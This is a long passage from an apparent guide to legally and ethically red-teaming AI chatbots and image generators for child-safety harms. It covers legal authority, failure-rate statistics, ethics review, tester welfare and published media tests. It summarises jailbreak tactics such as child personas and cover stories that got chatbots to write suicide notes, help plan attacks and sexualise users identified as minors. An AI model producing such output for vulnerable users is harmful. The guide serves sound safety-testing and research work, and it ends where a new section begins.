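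Choosing a testing partner requires care because an expert may lack the legal authority to generate CSAM. Thorn offers a red-teaming service, and its *The Importance of Child Safety Red Teaming for Your AI Company* carries an endorsement from OpenAI, but hiring Thorn does not give an American company permission to generate CSAM, since Thorn has none itself. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* instead commits the company, which makes image models, to working with law enforcement agencies "where possible" to test models legally before hosting them.

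The tester and the partner should agree in advance how to classify each result, because the tester will not be able to look at the images later. The labels "illegal", "not illegal" and "uncertain" may be enough. If the partner records only failures, the tester can't calculate a failure rate.

### Direct elicitation

Only direct elicitation tests the whole product as an offender would use it, including the filters, the model and any checks on the finished image. Mai and colleagues describe a study of intimate images of adults in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces onto nude images, and about 70% complied. No indirect test could have given such a clear answer, but nobody could lawfully repeat the study with photographs of children.

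Only people with legal authority should use this method for CSAM, and only for questions that the other methods cannot answer. Thorn advises developers to consult a lawyer first and to test throughout development instead of waiting until just before release. After each fix, developers should repeat the same request to check that the new version is less likely to fail.

The Tech Coalition recommends that child safety specialists and lawyers help decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a stand-in. It also advises companies to prepare for illegal output, since a lawful test can produce it by accident.

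### When to stop, and what the numbers mean

If an authorised tester runs 300 independent trials and gets no illegal images, the tester can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 1%, but this does not prove that the model never fails. If the model failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a quick rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of clean trials.

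A 1% failure rate would be alarming in a popular product, because a million hostile requests would produce about 10,000 illegal images. The tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.01%.

A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, for ending a test. The obvious rule for CSAM is to stop at the first illegal image. This keeps the harm low if the tester checks each output before requesting the next, but the tester learns little about how often the model fails.

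If the first failure comes on trial 40, the natural estimate is one in 40, or 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06% to 9%. At the lower end, a model would fail within its first 40 trials only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, it would get through the first 39 trials without failing only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives these ranges for other results:

| Result | Failure rates consistent with it at 95% confidence |
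| --- | --- |
| No failures in 30 trials | 0 to 9.5% |
| No failures in 300 trials | 0 to 1% |
| No failures in 3,000 trials | 0 to 0.1% |
| First failure on trial 10 | 0.25% to 34% |
| First failure on trial 40 | 0.06% to 9% |
| First failure on trial 300 | 0.008% to 1.2% |

The natural estimate, one divided by the number of trials, also tends to be too high. If many testers examine a model that fails 1% of the time, and each stops at the first failure, their estimates will average about 4.7%, because the few who see a failure almost immediately will report very high rates. A tester who stops early should therefore publish the interval and the stop rule as well as the estimate.

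Stopping early also makes it hard to show that a repair worked. Suppose the model fails on trial 40, the developer repairs it, and the new version passes 300 trials. Even if the repair did nothing, a single failure among those 340 trials would fall in the first 40 about 12% of the time. The developer would need about 760 clean trials after the repair to reduce that figure to 5%.

A tester could get a more precise estimate by continuing to the third or fifth failure, but this would create more illegal images. Whoever authorises the test should decide whether the extra precision justifies that. With lawful stand-ins, a tester can run thousands of trials and count every failure without creating illegal images. But the precise estimate this gives is only for the stand-in, so the tester has to choose between it and a rougher estimate for illegal images.

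All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what hostile users would do. Three hundred slight rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. The Tech Coalition notes that human experts are better at finding new kinds of attack, while automated tests cover more ground and produce more useful statistics. A team could use experts to find the weaknesses and then automated tests on lawful material to measure how common they are. The team would also need to keep updating the tests. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that a fixed benchmark soon goes out of date because offenders change their methods.

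Readers should be equally careful when they compare companies. A company that reports no failures may have a safe model, or it may have run only 30 easy tests. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million. A company may also report more failures than last year because it has become better at finding them. The Tech Coalition represents technology companies, which have an interest in playing down bad numbers, but its reasoning is sound.

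## Passing ethics review

Because a legal test can still hurt someone, most universities expect researchers to get approval from an ethics board before they start. American universities call these institutional review boards. The boards exist mainly to protect the people whom researchers study, so the first question for a red-teaming project is whether it studies people at all.

### Whether anyone is a human subject

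According to Stanford's *Human Subject*, US federal rules define a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information through intervention or interaction, or uses or generates identifiable private information. A chatbot is not a living individual, so a researcher who only prompts a model and records its replies is not studying human subjects, even if the replies are disturbing.

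Hired testers count as research subjects if the researcher collects information about them, such as their stress levels or how their backgrounds shape the attacks they try. If the researcher records only what the model did, the testers are workers rather than subjects, and the ethics board may have no formal say over their welfare even though they face most of the risk.

People whose likeness a tester uses are a harder case. If a researcher uploads a photograph of a real woman to see whether an image editor will undress her, the result might count as identifiable private information that the researcher has generated. One could also argue that a fake picture contains no information about her. A board can avoid having to settle this by requiring written consent from anyone whose photograph the researcher uses.

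Other users of a live service become research subjects if the tester talks to them and records what they say. A moderator who happens to read a flagged test conversation is probably not a subject, but would be if the study measured how quickly or how well moderators respond.

The definition comes from the Common Rule, a regulation that about 20 federal departments and agencies apply to research they conduct or support. AmeriCorps joined them with *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024). Many universities apply the rule to all their research, whoever pays for it, but a company testing its own product with its own money is usually outside it. The University of South Alabama's *Common Rule Revisions* lists journalism among the activities that do not count as research. A newspaper can therefore run a test without the board review a university would need, although the risk to other people is the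 same.

British universities have no equivalent regulation for this kind of research. They follow their own policies and their funders' conditions, which often cover risks to the researcher as well.

### Rules on deceiving people

Journalists and campaign groups have often tested services by posing as teenagers. An academic who wants to pose as a 13-year-old has to show the board who would be deceived and why that is acceptable.

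Under section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule, a board can waive or alter the usual requirement for informed consent if the study meets five conditions:

1. It poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects, which roughly means the risks of daily life or a routine medical or psychological examination.
2. The researcher could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable private information, the researcher could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
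4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
5. The researcher will give subjects further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The last condition usually means a debriefing, in which the researcher explains the deception. Under University of Pittsburgh guidance, a board may decide against a debriefing that would cause an unreasonable risk of harm. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* gives a test for the fourth condition: the deception must not expose people to more risk than they would have accepted if they had known the truth.

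Psychologists have a second set of rules in the American Psychological Association's ethics code. Standard 8.07 allows deception only if the study has significant value and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers may never deceive people about a study reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 lets them delay or withhold a debriefing for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm.

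The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts older principles of medical research ethics to computing. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm), justice, and respect for law and public interest. Under the report, researchers should consider everyone their work might affect, whether or not those people count as subjects. This makes it more useful for red-teaming than the Common Rule, because a test may have no formal subjects and still affect many people.

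### Posing as a 13-year-old

A tester who talks only to a chatbot deceives no one in the conversation. The Common Rule normally does not apply to such a test, and there is no participant who would be protected under the psychologists' code.

Applying the Menlo principles still raises some practical problems. A tester who poses as a child probably breaches the service's terms by lying about their age. If the persona draws the chatbot into sexual role play, the saved transcript may describe a child sexually, which can be a crime in Canada. Some companies have staff who review conversations about suicide and may alert a parent or the police, so a persona that threatens suicide could lead an ambulance crew to look for a child who does not exist. The board should ask the tester to find out how the service handles such conversations and to have a way of calling off a response quickly.

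The same persona is much harder to get approved on a service where other people take part, such as a game with chat. An adult stranger might start a sexual conversation with the supposed child. The researcher would then hold evidence that could send an identifiable person to prison, which is far more than minimal risk, so the board could not grant a waiver. A real child might also befriend the persona and confide in it. Few parents would agree to that, and the Common Rule normally requires a parent's permission before a child takes part in research.

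Debriefing would not undo the harm. An adult who learned that the "girl" was a researcher could delete the evidence before the police arrived, and a child who learned it would lose a friend. The board could waive debriefing, but the study would still fail the minimal-risk condition. Such a test may nevertheless be lawful, like the Predator Hunters sting in *R v TL*.

A safer design keeps strangers out of the test. The researchers can control both accounts, one posing as the child and the other as an unknown adult, and check whether the service lets the adult contact the child. Alternatively, the child's account can reject all messages and record only what the service recommends. This second design also has a formal advantage, because the Common Rule exempts some observation of public behaviour from review, but when the subjects are children, the exemption applies only if the researcher takes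 no part in what they are doing.

### What approval cannot do, and what a board should ask for

Ethics approval gives no legal immunity, so a researcher who generates CSAM with a board's approval still commits an offence. Under the Common Rule, boards can approve research, require changes or reject it, but they cannot excuse a crime. British ethics committees cannot do so either.

Approval can still help as evidence. In England, it would help show that a person charged with possessing illegal images was a genuine researcher, which is what the court in *Atkins* wanted to know. It would also support the academic research excuse for possessing attack instructions. It would help less in an American case under section 2252A, which has no research defence, though it might influence a prosecutor's decision or a judge's sentence. An application that describes a plan to produce illegal images can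 also hurt the researcher, because it proves that the researcher produced them deliberately.

Before approving a test that might produce illegal content, a board should ask for at least four things:

- Written legal advice from a criminal lawyer, covering every country where the testers, servers and partners are. It should say which offence each step might commit and which defence or authorisation would cover it.
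- A stop rule that says what ends the test and who decides. It should cover a tester's distress as well as an illegal output.
- A secure storage plan that includes automatic logs and backups. Many laptops copy new files to a cloud account without asking, so one illegal image can quickly become several.
- A named person who is responsible for the test, can halt it at any time and will answer questions from the police. This should be a senior member of staff, not the student who types the prompts.

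The board should never ask for sample outputs, because a researcher who attached an illegal image to the application would be distributing it to the whole committee.

### A worked procedure from Universities UK

Universities UK, which represents the heads of British universities, published guidance on security-sensitive research in 2012 and revised it in 2019. It deals mainly with terrorist and extremist material. Its approach would work as follows for a doctoral student who wants to find out whether chatbots will write propaganda or attack instructions:

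1. The student declares on the ethics form that the project involves security-sensitive material. This sends it for closer review.
2. The student acknowledges that the police may monitor some extremist websites, and that visits from a university address could lead to enquiries.
3. The university provides a secure, password-protected store on its own servers. The student saves the chatbots' outputs there, and not on a personal laptop or memory stick.
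4. The student does not email the material to anyone.
5. A named university officer knows that the project exists. If a colleague finds something alarming or the police call, that officer is the first contact and can quickly confirm that the material belongs to approved research.

These steps would have helped Rizwaan Sabir, the Nottingham master's student. The al-Qaeda manual would have stayed in the store instead of reaching a clerical worker, and an officer could have explained it to the police in one phone call.

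The procedure gives the university a record of who is reading what, and some academics worry that this discourages legitimate work on terrorism. For a student collecting attack instructions, the procedure still seems worthwhile, because the record is good evidence of a reasonable excuse under section 58.

A university should not use the same procedure for CSAM. Without a research defence, making the image would be an offence however carefully it was stored, and the stored copy would be evidence.

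### What the work does to testers

Testing can expose researchers to harmful content, which Mai and colleagues list among the risks that a legal exemption would not fully resolve. There is little direct evidence of how CSAM affects red-teamers, and Kale and colleagues treat this as an open problem. Ethics boards therefore have to rely on studies of testers who handled other content and of content moderators, who review what users post.

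*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single red-teaming session affected 20 people in South Korea. The participants had attended universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on, and spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots insult people like them. Their average rise in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes (*d* = 1.08), which psychologists consider a large effect. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants.

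The study had no comparison group, and it took its second measurement straight after the task, so it can't show whether the distress lasted. It does show that a tester's enthusiasm is a poor guide to their safety, since 14 of the 20 said the session was too short.

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 content workers in the summer of 2023, nine of whom did red-teaming, and interviewed 22. Workers with more hours of exposure each week slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the link was slightly stronger for hours worked without a break (0.43). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, but some people described guilt, constant alertness and being unable to watch ordinary films about crime. The better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made it produce.

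*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that a moderator looks at something another person made, whereas a red-teamer plays the offender and helps to make it. The paper cites a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman, although they knew she did not exist. It also cites trauma among slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed. Typing prompts is very different from these activities, so the comparisons make the explanation plausible but don't establish how large the effect is.

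The best figures for moderators come from Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. They surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company, about a third of whom had seen CSAM at work. Almost a quarter (24.4%) had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content every day were worse off than those who saw it weekly or less often. Pendse and colleagues quote a figure of 93.1% from an earlier survey led by Spence, but Spence and DeMarco put the figure in the earlier research at 34.6%, so the higher number looks like a mistake.

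### Which protections help

Researchers have recommended many ways to protect testers but have rarely measured whether these protections work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early Anthropic study, describes giving testers clear warnings, paying them for their time instead of setting quotas, and encouraging them to alternate with less harmful tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* adds breaks, mood monitoring and a choice of topics.

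Blurring is one of the few measures that researchers have tested in an experiment. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports on 309 people who were randomly assigned to see disturbing images blurred, in greyscale or unaltered, and judged whether the images broke a platform's rules. Neither blurring nor greyscale measurably affected mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories in the minutes afterwards. People who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may be why blurring did not help.

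In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70 per cent chose unaltered images. Those who chose blurring or greyscale again did no better on mood or anxiety. Few participants in either experiment had worked as moderators, and each saw only 32 images, so the results may not apply to months of full-time work. Lewitzka and colleagues also cite an earlier trial with working moderators, in which greyscale improved positive feelings and blurring reduced them. A board should therefore let testers use these tools but not accept them as the main protection. The tools also offer no legal protection, because a tester who sees a blurred version of an illegal file has still viewed that file.

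The case for time limits is stronger but indirect. Both the sleep results and the moderator survey link more exposure to worse outcomes, although neither proves that exposure was the cause. The red-teamers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful content, in stretches of about an hour and a half a day. None of these studies compared different limits, so a board has to rely on its own judgement when it sets one.

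Researchers need to do more than mention the right to opt out on a consent form. *Going PLACES* (2026), a red-teaming exercise for students, told participants and their supervisors that anyone could leave at any time without consequences. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, which one person did. They also screened applicants for signs of trauma and turned away seven.

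Workplaces can undermine such a right. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming or related work in China and found that most of their companies provided no formal psychological support. At one company, men who disliked testing for pornography left or moved to other work, and managers gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one interviewee, but it suggests that any board should ask who will do the work when somebody opts out. It will most likely fall to junior staff and students. In one case they describe, the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns.

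Evidence on counselling is mixed. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, people who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their overall distress was not significantly lower. People who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure, so an outside counsellor who reports nothing to the employer would be sensible. Red-teamers often have to keep their findings secret, so their confidentiality agreements should explicitly let them discuss the work in counselling.

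Training may help people cope, but the main study cannot show how much. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who were offered its resilience programme. Over about a year, secondary trauma did not rise significantly, but burnout got slightly worse. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers work for TaskUs. Only 131 moderators remained in the data at the last stage, and those who coped worst may have left.

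A cheaper measure is to give testers a prepared list of prompts. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring not to have invented the prompts. A prepared list suits a test that measures how often a known attack works, but not a search for new attacks, which depends on the tester's imagination.

### The child in the picture

Survivors of child sexual abuse have long argued that a picture of their abuse continues the crime. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court quoted a woman whose uncle had abused her when she was a child. Pictures of the abuse had spread online, and she wrote that "the crime has never really stopped and will never really stop". The Court accepted that each person who possesses such pictures adds to the victim's injury, and held that each possessor must pay a share of her losses.

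AI extends this injury to events that never happened. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who retrain models on existing abuse images to show a particular victim in new poses and new acts of violence. A woman rescued 20 years ago can therefore appear in new abuse images today. Mai and colleagues conclude that generating such an image is itself a revictimisation. On this view, a tester who generates one also injures the victim, whatever the reason for the test.

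A test can wrong the victim even if the image disappears within minutes and the victim never hears of it, just as a man who hides a camera in a changing room wrongs people who never find out. The tester also can't guarantee that the image will disappear, because American providers have to preserve what they report to NCMEC.

The argument is convincing where the image shows a real child, and it rules out some tests even if a minister has authorised them. Testers should never name a real child in a prompt or upload a child's photograph. An adult might offer a childhood photograph of themselves, but testers can learn much of the same about whether an image editor will undress a real person by using a current photograph of a consenting adult.

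Testers should also not generate images with a model that an offender has trained on a known victim. This rule conflicts with one of the better reasons for authorising testers, which is to find out whether an offender's model does what its seller promises. Testers can often use Gaussian probing to check this without producing an image. Mai and colleagues raise the same concern about adults, since sampling from a model suspected of imitating a particular woman could create new intimate images of her.

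An image of an invented child, by contrast, may injure no identifiable person. But if the model's training data included abuse images, which an outside tester usually can't check, an apparently invented face may resemble a real victim. A strict version of the survivors' argument would forbid generating any realistic CSAM with such a model. A less strict version would weigh that risk against the protection a repaired model might give children, but still count each additional image as a harm. On either view, a tester should not produce 50 illegal images to get a more precise failure rate if five would show that the model needs repair.

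Researchers and board members are poorly placed to decide this alone. Kale and colleagues urge AI companies to ask survivors what they think about revictimisation and training data that still contains some abuse images. A board could invite a survivors' organisation to comment on a proposed test before approving it, without asking anyone to look at an image or describe their own abuse.

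## How journalists and campaign groups test

Newspapers, broadcasters and campaign groups have run many of the best-known tests of chatbots, usually without seeking approval from an ethics board. Criminal law still applies to journalists and campaigners, and a US appeals court has refused to make an exception for a reporter who handled CSAM.

### The reporter who traded images

Lawrence Matthews had been a broadcast journalist for more than 25 years and had won a Peabody Award. In 1995 he made a three-part radio series about child pornography on the internet, and told the FBI about a woman who had offered him her children for prostitution. He then went freelance and kept visiting chat rooms. In the second half of 1996, the FBI documented about 160 illegal photographs that he had sent or received. Matthews said he was researching a story, and that traders would talk only to people who sent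 images, because sending them showed they were not from the police.

Matthews had little to support this account. Agents who searched his home found no notes on the subject. He said he had given seven or eight pages to a former lawyer, but he could not produce them. He had also met an FBI agent that September without mentioning that he was trading images.

The trial judge would not let Matthews tell a jury about his journalistic purpose. He pleaded guilty to one count of receiving child pornography and one of transmitting it, but kept his right to appeal against that ruling. He lost the appeal in *United States of America v. Lawrence Charles Matthews* (Motz, 2000). The three appeal judges assumed that his account was true, so their decision would apply equally to a reporter who had kept perfect notes.

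The courts relied on the reasoning in *New York v. Ferber* that circulating sexual images of real children harms those children. A journalist's good purpose does not reduce that harm. One justice in *Ferber* thought that showing such material to research scientists could not be a crime, but no other justice joined his opinion. Congress later considered a defence for material of serious value and rejected it.

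Matthews also argued that the law should punish only people with a bad motive. The judges replied that knowing what he was sending and receiving was enough. They had recently rejected a similar argument from a small-town mayor who said he had sold crack cocaine as part of his own undercover investigation.

Matthews received an 18-month sentence, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and went to prison after exhausting his appeals.

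Matthews's case concerned photographs of real children. A reporter who generated an image of an invented child could raise a First Amendment argument that he could not, but relying on it would be reckless because the generator might produce an image of a recognisable child. English law lists journalism as a possible excuse for possessing attack instructions, but not for making an indecent image of a child.

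### The images Facebook asked for

In 2017 BBC reporters used Facebook's reporting button to flag 100 sexualised photographs of children. Facebook left 82 of them up, according to *Facebook reported BBC journalists to the police* (Ponsford, 2017). The reporters also flagged the accounts of five convicted paedophiles, whom Facebook's rules banned from the site. Facebook removed none of the accounts (Fortune, 2017).

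A Facebook representative, Simon Milner, agreed to an interview on condition that the BBC first sent the company the images it wanted to discuss. According to Gizmodo, after the BBC sent them, Facebook cancelled the interview and reported the journalists to the Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre, a British policing body. Facebook said it had followed standard industry practice, because it is illegal for anyone to distribute such images.

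Facebook treated the reporters badly, but it had a point about the law. A company can't authorise a journalist to send it an illegal image, even by asking for one. The BBC could have given Facebook the page addresses and the BBC's complaint reference numbers instead. A reporter who tests an image generator can give the company the account name and the time of each request, so its staff can check their own logs.

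### What the press codes allow

Most of these tests involve some deception, even if only a false date of birth. The BBC's editorial guidelines allow deception if there is a clear public interest and the team cannot get the material openly. The deception must be the minimum necessary, and a senior editor must consider the plan first. The Editors' Code, which binds most British newspapers, generally permits subterfuge only in the public interest and when no other means would work. An editor who relies on the public interest must be able to explain how they reached the decision at the time, but the code does not require a particular person's approval. The US Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to avoid undercover methods unless open ones "will not yield information vital to the public". Its code is voluntary and has no approval step.

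Academic rules on deception are meant to protect the person being studied, whereas press codes let a reporter harm someone's interests if the public needs to know what that person is doing. A university board asks whether the risk is minimal and whether subjects will be debriefed, while an editor asks whether the test is in the public interest and gives the subject a chance to reply. The board is also separate from the research team, but the editor who approves a test usually wants the story. No press regulator supervises campaign groups, and many have no ethics board, so they have to choose which rules to follow.

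### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each persona and recorded conversations of up to two hours. If ChatGPT refused, they tried a simple cover story. They obtained harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, including suicide notes addressed to the first girl's family and friends.

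They then sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software query a model directly. They labelled a response harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful.

That percentage is less precise than it looks. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful responses through the API, and those 36 did so about 89% of the time. The result therefore depends mainly on which 60 prompts the researchers chose, and repeating each one 20 times adds little precision. If the prompts were a random sample of what troubled teenagers ask, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Treating all 1,200 responses as independent would wrongly reduce it to three points.

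The API result is also weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats children, because the test used no child accounts and only one of the 60 prompts includes an age. The conversations on the teenagers' accounts are better evidence, although ChatGPT gave some of the harmful answers only after testers gave it a cover story.

O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reviewed more than three hours of the ChatGPT interactions for their Associated Press article, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. They found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings and often mentioned a crisis hotline before or alongside the dangerous advice. OpenAI told them it was still improving how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations, but did not directly address the findings.

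The test carried little legal risk because the teenagers did not exist and the researchers plainly did not want anyone to act on the replies.

### Ten chatbots and a planned attack

In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN tested whether ten chatbots would help someone plan violence. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks or antisemitic ideas.

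Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), show that "help" included telling users where to buy weapons near a particular place and giving them the layouts of schools and political offices.

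Anyone can find much of this with a search engine, so the study does not show how much the chatbots would help an attacker. It is better evidence of whether a chatbot connects a request for a map with earlier violent remarks. Gizmodo thought the findings were limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 18 scenarios, small differences between chatbots mean little, but the difference between one that always helped and one that usually refused is too large to be luck.

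This test would have carried more legal risk than *Fake Friend* if anyone had run it in the UK. The address of a gun shop is useful to people in general, so on its own it should fall outside the ban on possessing attack instructions. Advice on which weapon would cause the most deaths is more likely to be covered. A CNN reporter could have relied on the excuse for journalism, but a CCDH researcher could not have been sure of having an excuse.

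### Fifty hours with companion chatbots

Character.AI lets users create chatbots with their own personalities and publish them for others to talk to. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a study with the child safety group Heat Initiative, tested 50 of these bots using child accounts run by adult researchers. The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten bots likely to appeal to each. Every bot already had at least 5,000 interactions with users.

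The researchers talked to each bot for 15 minutes and revealed the child's age within the first five. They dropped bots that gave only perfunctory replies and went on to longer conversations with the other 26. Over about 50 hours they counted 669 harmful responses:

| Type of harm | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
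| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The study's summary gives this as one harmful interaction every five minutes. A rate per minute depends on how fast the researchers typed, and a percentage of all responses would have been easier to compare with other tests. The selection of bots probably also raised the rate. The first round took 12.5 hours, so about three-quarters of the time went on the 26 bots most willing to engage. Researchers raised sensitive topics in some conversations, and the bots did in others. These choices make the figure a poor estimate of what an average child would encounter, but they do not explain why bots produced any sexual conversation with a user identified as 12 or 13.

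No child took part, and the reported exchanges were text, which carries less legal risk than images. But the groups put the full transcripts online. American obscenity law might apply to the transcripts, and a Canadian reader who downloaded them might be breaking Canada's law on written material. Publishing a short description of the sexual exchanges and giving regulators the transcripts on request would have been safer for everyone.

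### Reporters test Grok on themselves

After X announced limits on Grok's image editing in January 2026, nine Reuters journalists tested whether and when the chatbot would still produce sexualized images of people without their consent (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). The reporters, who were in the United States and the UK, uploaded photographs of themselves or colleagues in ordinary clothes (Gairola, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, 2026).

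Reuters reporters told Grok that the person shown had not agreed to the picture, or would find it humiliating. Malwarebytes reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, they tried another 43 prompts, and Grok produced sexualised images in response to 29. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters could therefore show that the problem remained, but not whether it had improved.

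The reporters also gave the same prompts to products from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all refused. This comparison showed that a company could block these requests if it chose to. xAI answered Reuters with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", according to dev.ua.

Reporters avoided most of the legal problem by using pictures of themselves and their colleagues, because editing a self-portrait has no victim and a colleague can consent. TechStory reports that some of the photographs also showed friends. Colleagues and friends need to know that the result may be degrading as well as revealing, and to agree to that before the reporter uploads anything.

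### What the companies object to

OpenAI called the violence study's methods "flawed and misleading", according to The Guardian's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Companies often complain that testers' prompts are nothing like ordinary use. This is true of all four tests, so a 53% failure rate on dangerous questions does not mean that 53% of teenagers' conversations are dangerous. But safeguards exist for unusual conversations, so testing them with unusual prompts is reasonable.

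Google objected that the violence study tested an older model that no longer powered its Gemini chatbot. MobileSyrup reports that OpenAI also cited a newer model, while Microsoft cited new safety features and Meta cited a "fix". These replies may be accurate, but they do not show that the newer versions are safer. When CCDH tested GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model after the one in *Fake Friend*, 53% of its responses were harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4's in the same exercise.

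CCDH tested ChatGPT again in November 2026, after OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives a harmful response rate of 41%, rising to 82% when researchers used simple ways to get round a refusal. These figures come from separate exercises, so they do not show a trend. A company that says it has fixed a fault could let the testers run the original prompts again to check.

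Some companies reply that the testers broke their terms of service. The heads of Nomi and Replika, two companion apps, responded to research on such apps by saying their products were only for adults. An adults-only rule does not show whether a child can get in, which is what some tests check. The rule could still matter in a contract dispute, although CCDH reported that OpenAI took no action against the accounts CCDH had set up as 13-year-olds.

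The Youth AI Safety Institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for children. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teenage version in August, using the same prompts and kinds of account each time. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, they discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders without triggering an alert to the parent. They received alerts only on accounts they had used to discuss sensitive topics for weeks, and concluded that the alert system depends on an account's history.

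OpenAI offered another explanation, telling Fried (2026) for *Not safe for kids* that much of the testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Both explanations fit the published results, because an account with weeks of history has also had time to finish linking. The testers could tell the two explanations apart by opening new accounts, waiting a few days and then starting the same conversations. Until someone does this, the finding shows that a parent may get no alert on the first day, but not that serious messages fail to trigger alerts later.

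OpenAI's answer to another finding is weaker. The testers judged that ChatGPT missed more than one in four cases in which it should have referred a teenager to crisis support. OpenAI replied that it was showing hotline details to under-18s more often than before. Both can be true, because ChatGPT could show the details more often and still miss that many cases.

Testers also have interests of their own. CCDH asks readers of *Fake Friend* for donations and says the research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) points out. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses its industry funding and says it keeps full editorial control.

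### Checks before publication

An editor who receives the results of such a test should be able to answer yes to each of these questions before publishing:

1. Does a dated note, written before the first prompt, explain the public interest, why open methods would not work and who approved the deception?
2. Has a criminal lawyer read the test plan and the draft, and considered the countries where people will read any transcripts?
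3. Did every person whose photograph the team used agree in writing, both to the editing and to publication?
4. Did the team keep children and unsuspecting strangers out of the conversations?
5. Does the story give the test dates, the product and version, the registered age and whether the team used the app or the API?
6. Were the features under test switched on, and has the team asked the company how long they take to start working?
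7. Does the story state how many different prompts the team used, as well as how many responses it collected?
8. Has someone who did not run the test labelled a sample of the responses without knowing which product wrote them?
9. Does the headline describe failures on hostile prompts, without implying that ordinary users see them equally often?
10. Has a reporter repeated the most important prompts in the week before publication, if it is lawful to do so?
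11. Has the company received account names, times and a written description of the failures, with no illegal images attached, and had time to check its logs?
12. Has the team removed working prompts, doses, methods and suicide notes, as the Associated Press did when it reported on *Fake Friend*?
13. Does the story disclose who paid for the test and whether they are suing, lobbying or raising money over the same issue?

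## Stopping, reporting and deleting when a test produces illegal material

Even a test designed to stay lawful can return an image that looks like CSAM. For example, a request for a nude adult may produce someone who looks 13. The tester's actions in the next few hours can affect whether they have a defence and how many other people handle the image.

### What to do first

These steps are for a tester who has no official authority and did not mean to produce the image. An authorised tester should follow the conditions of the authorisation.

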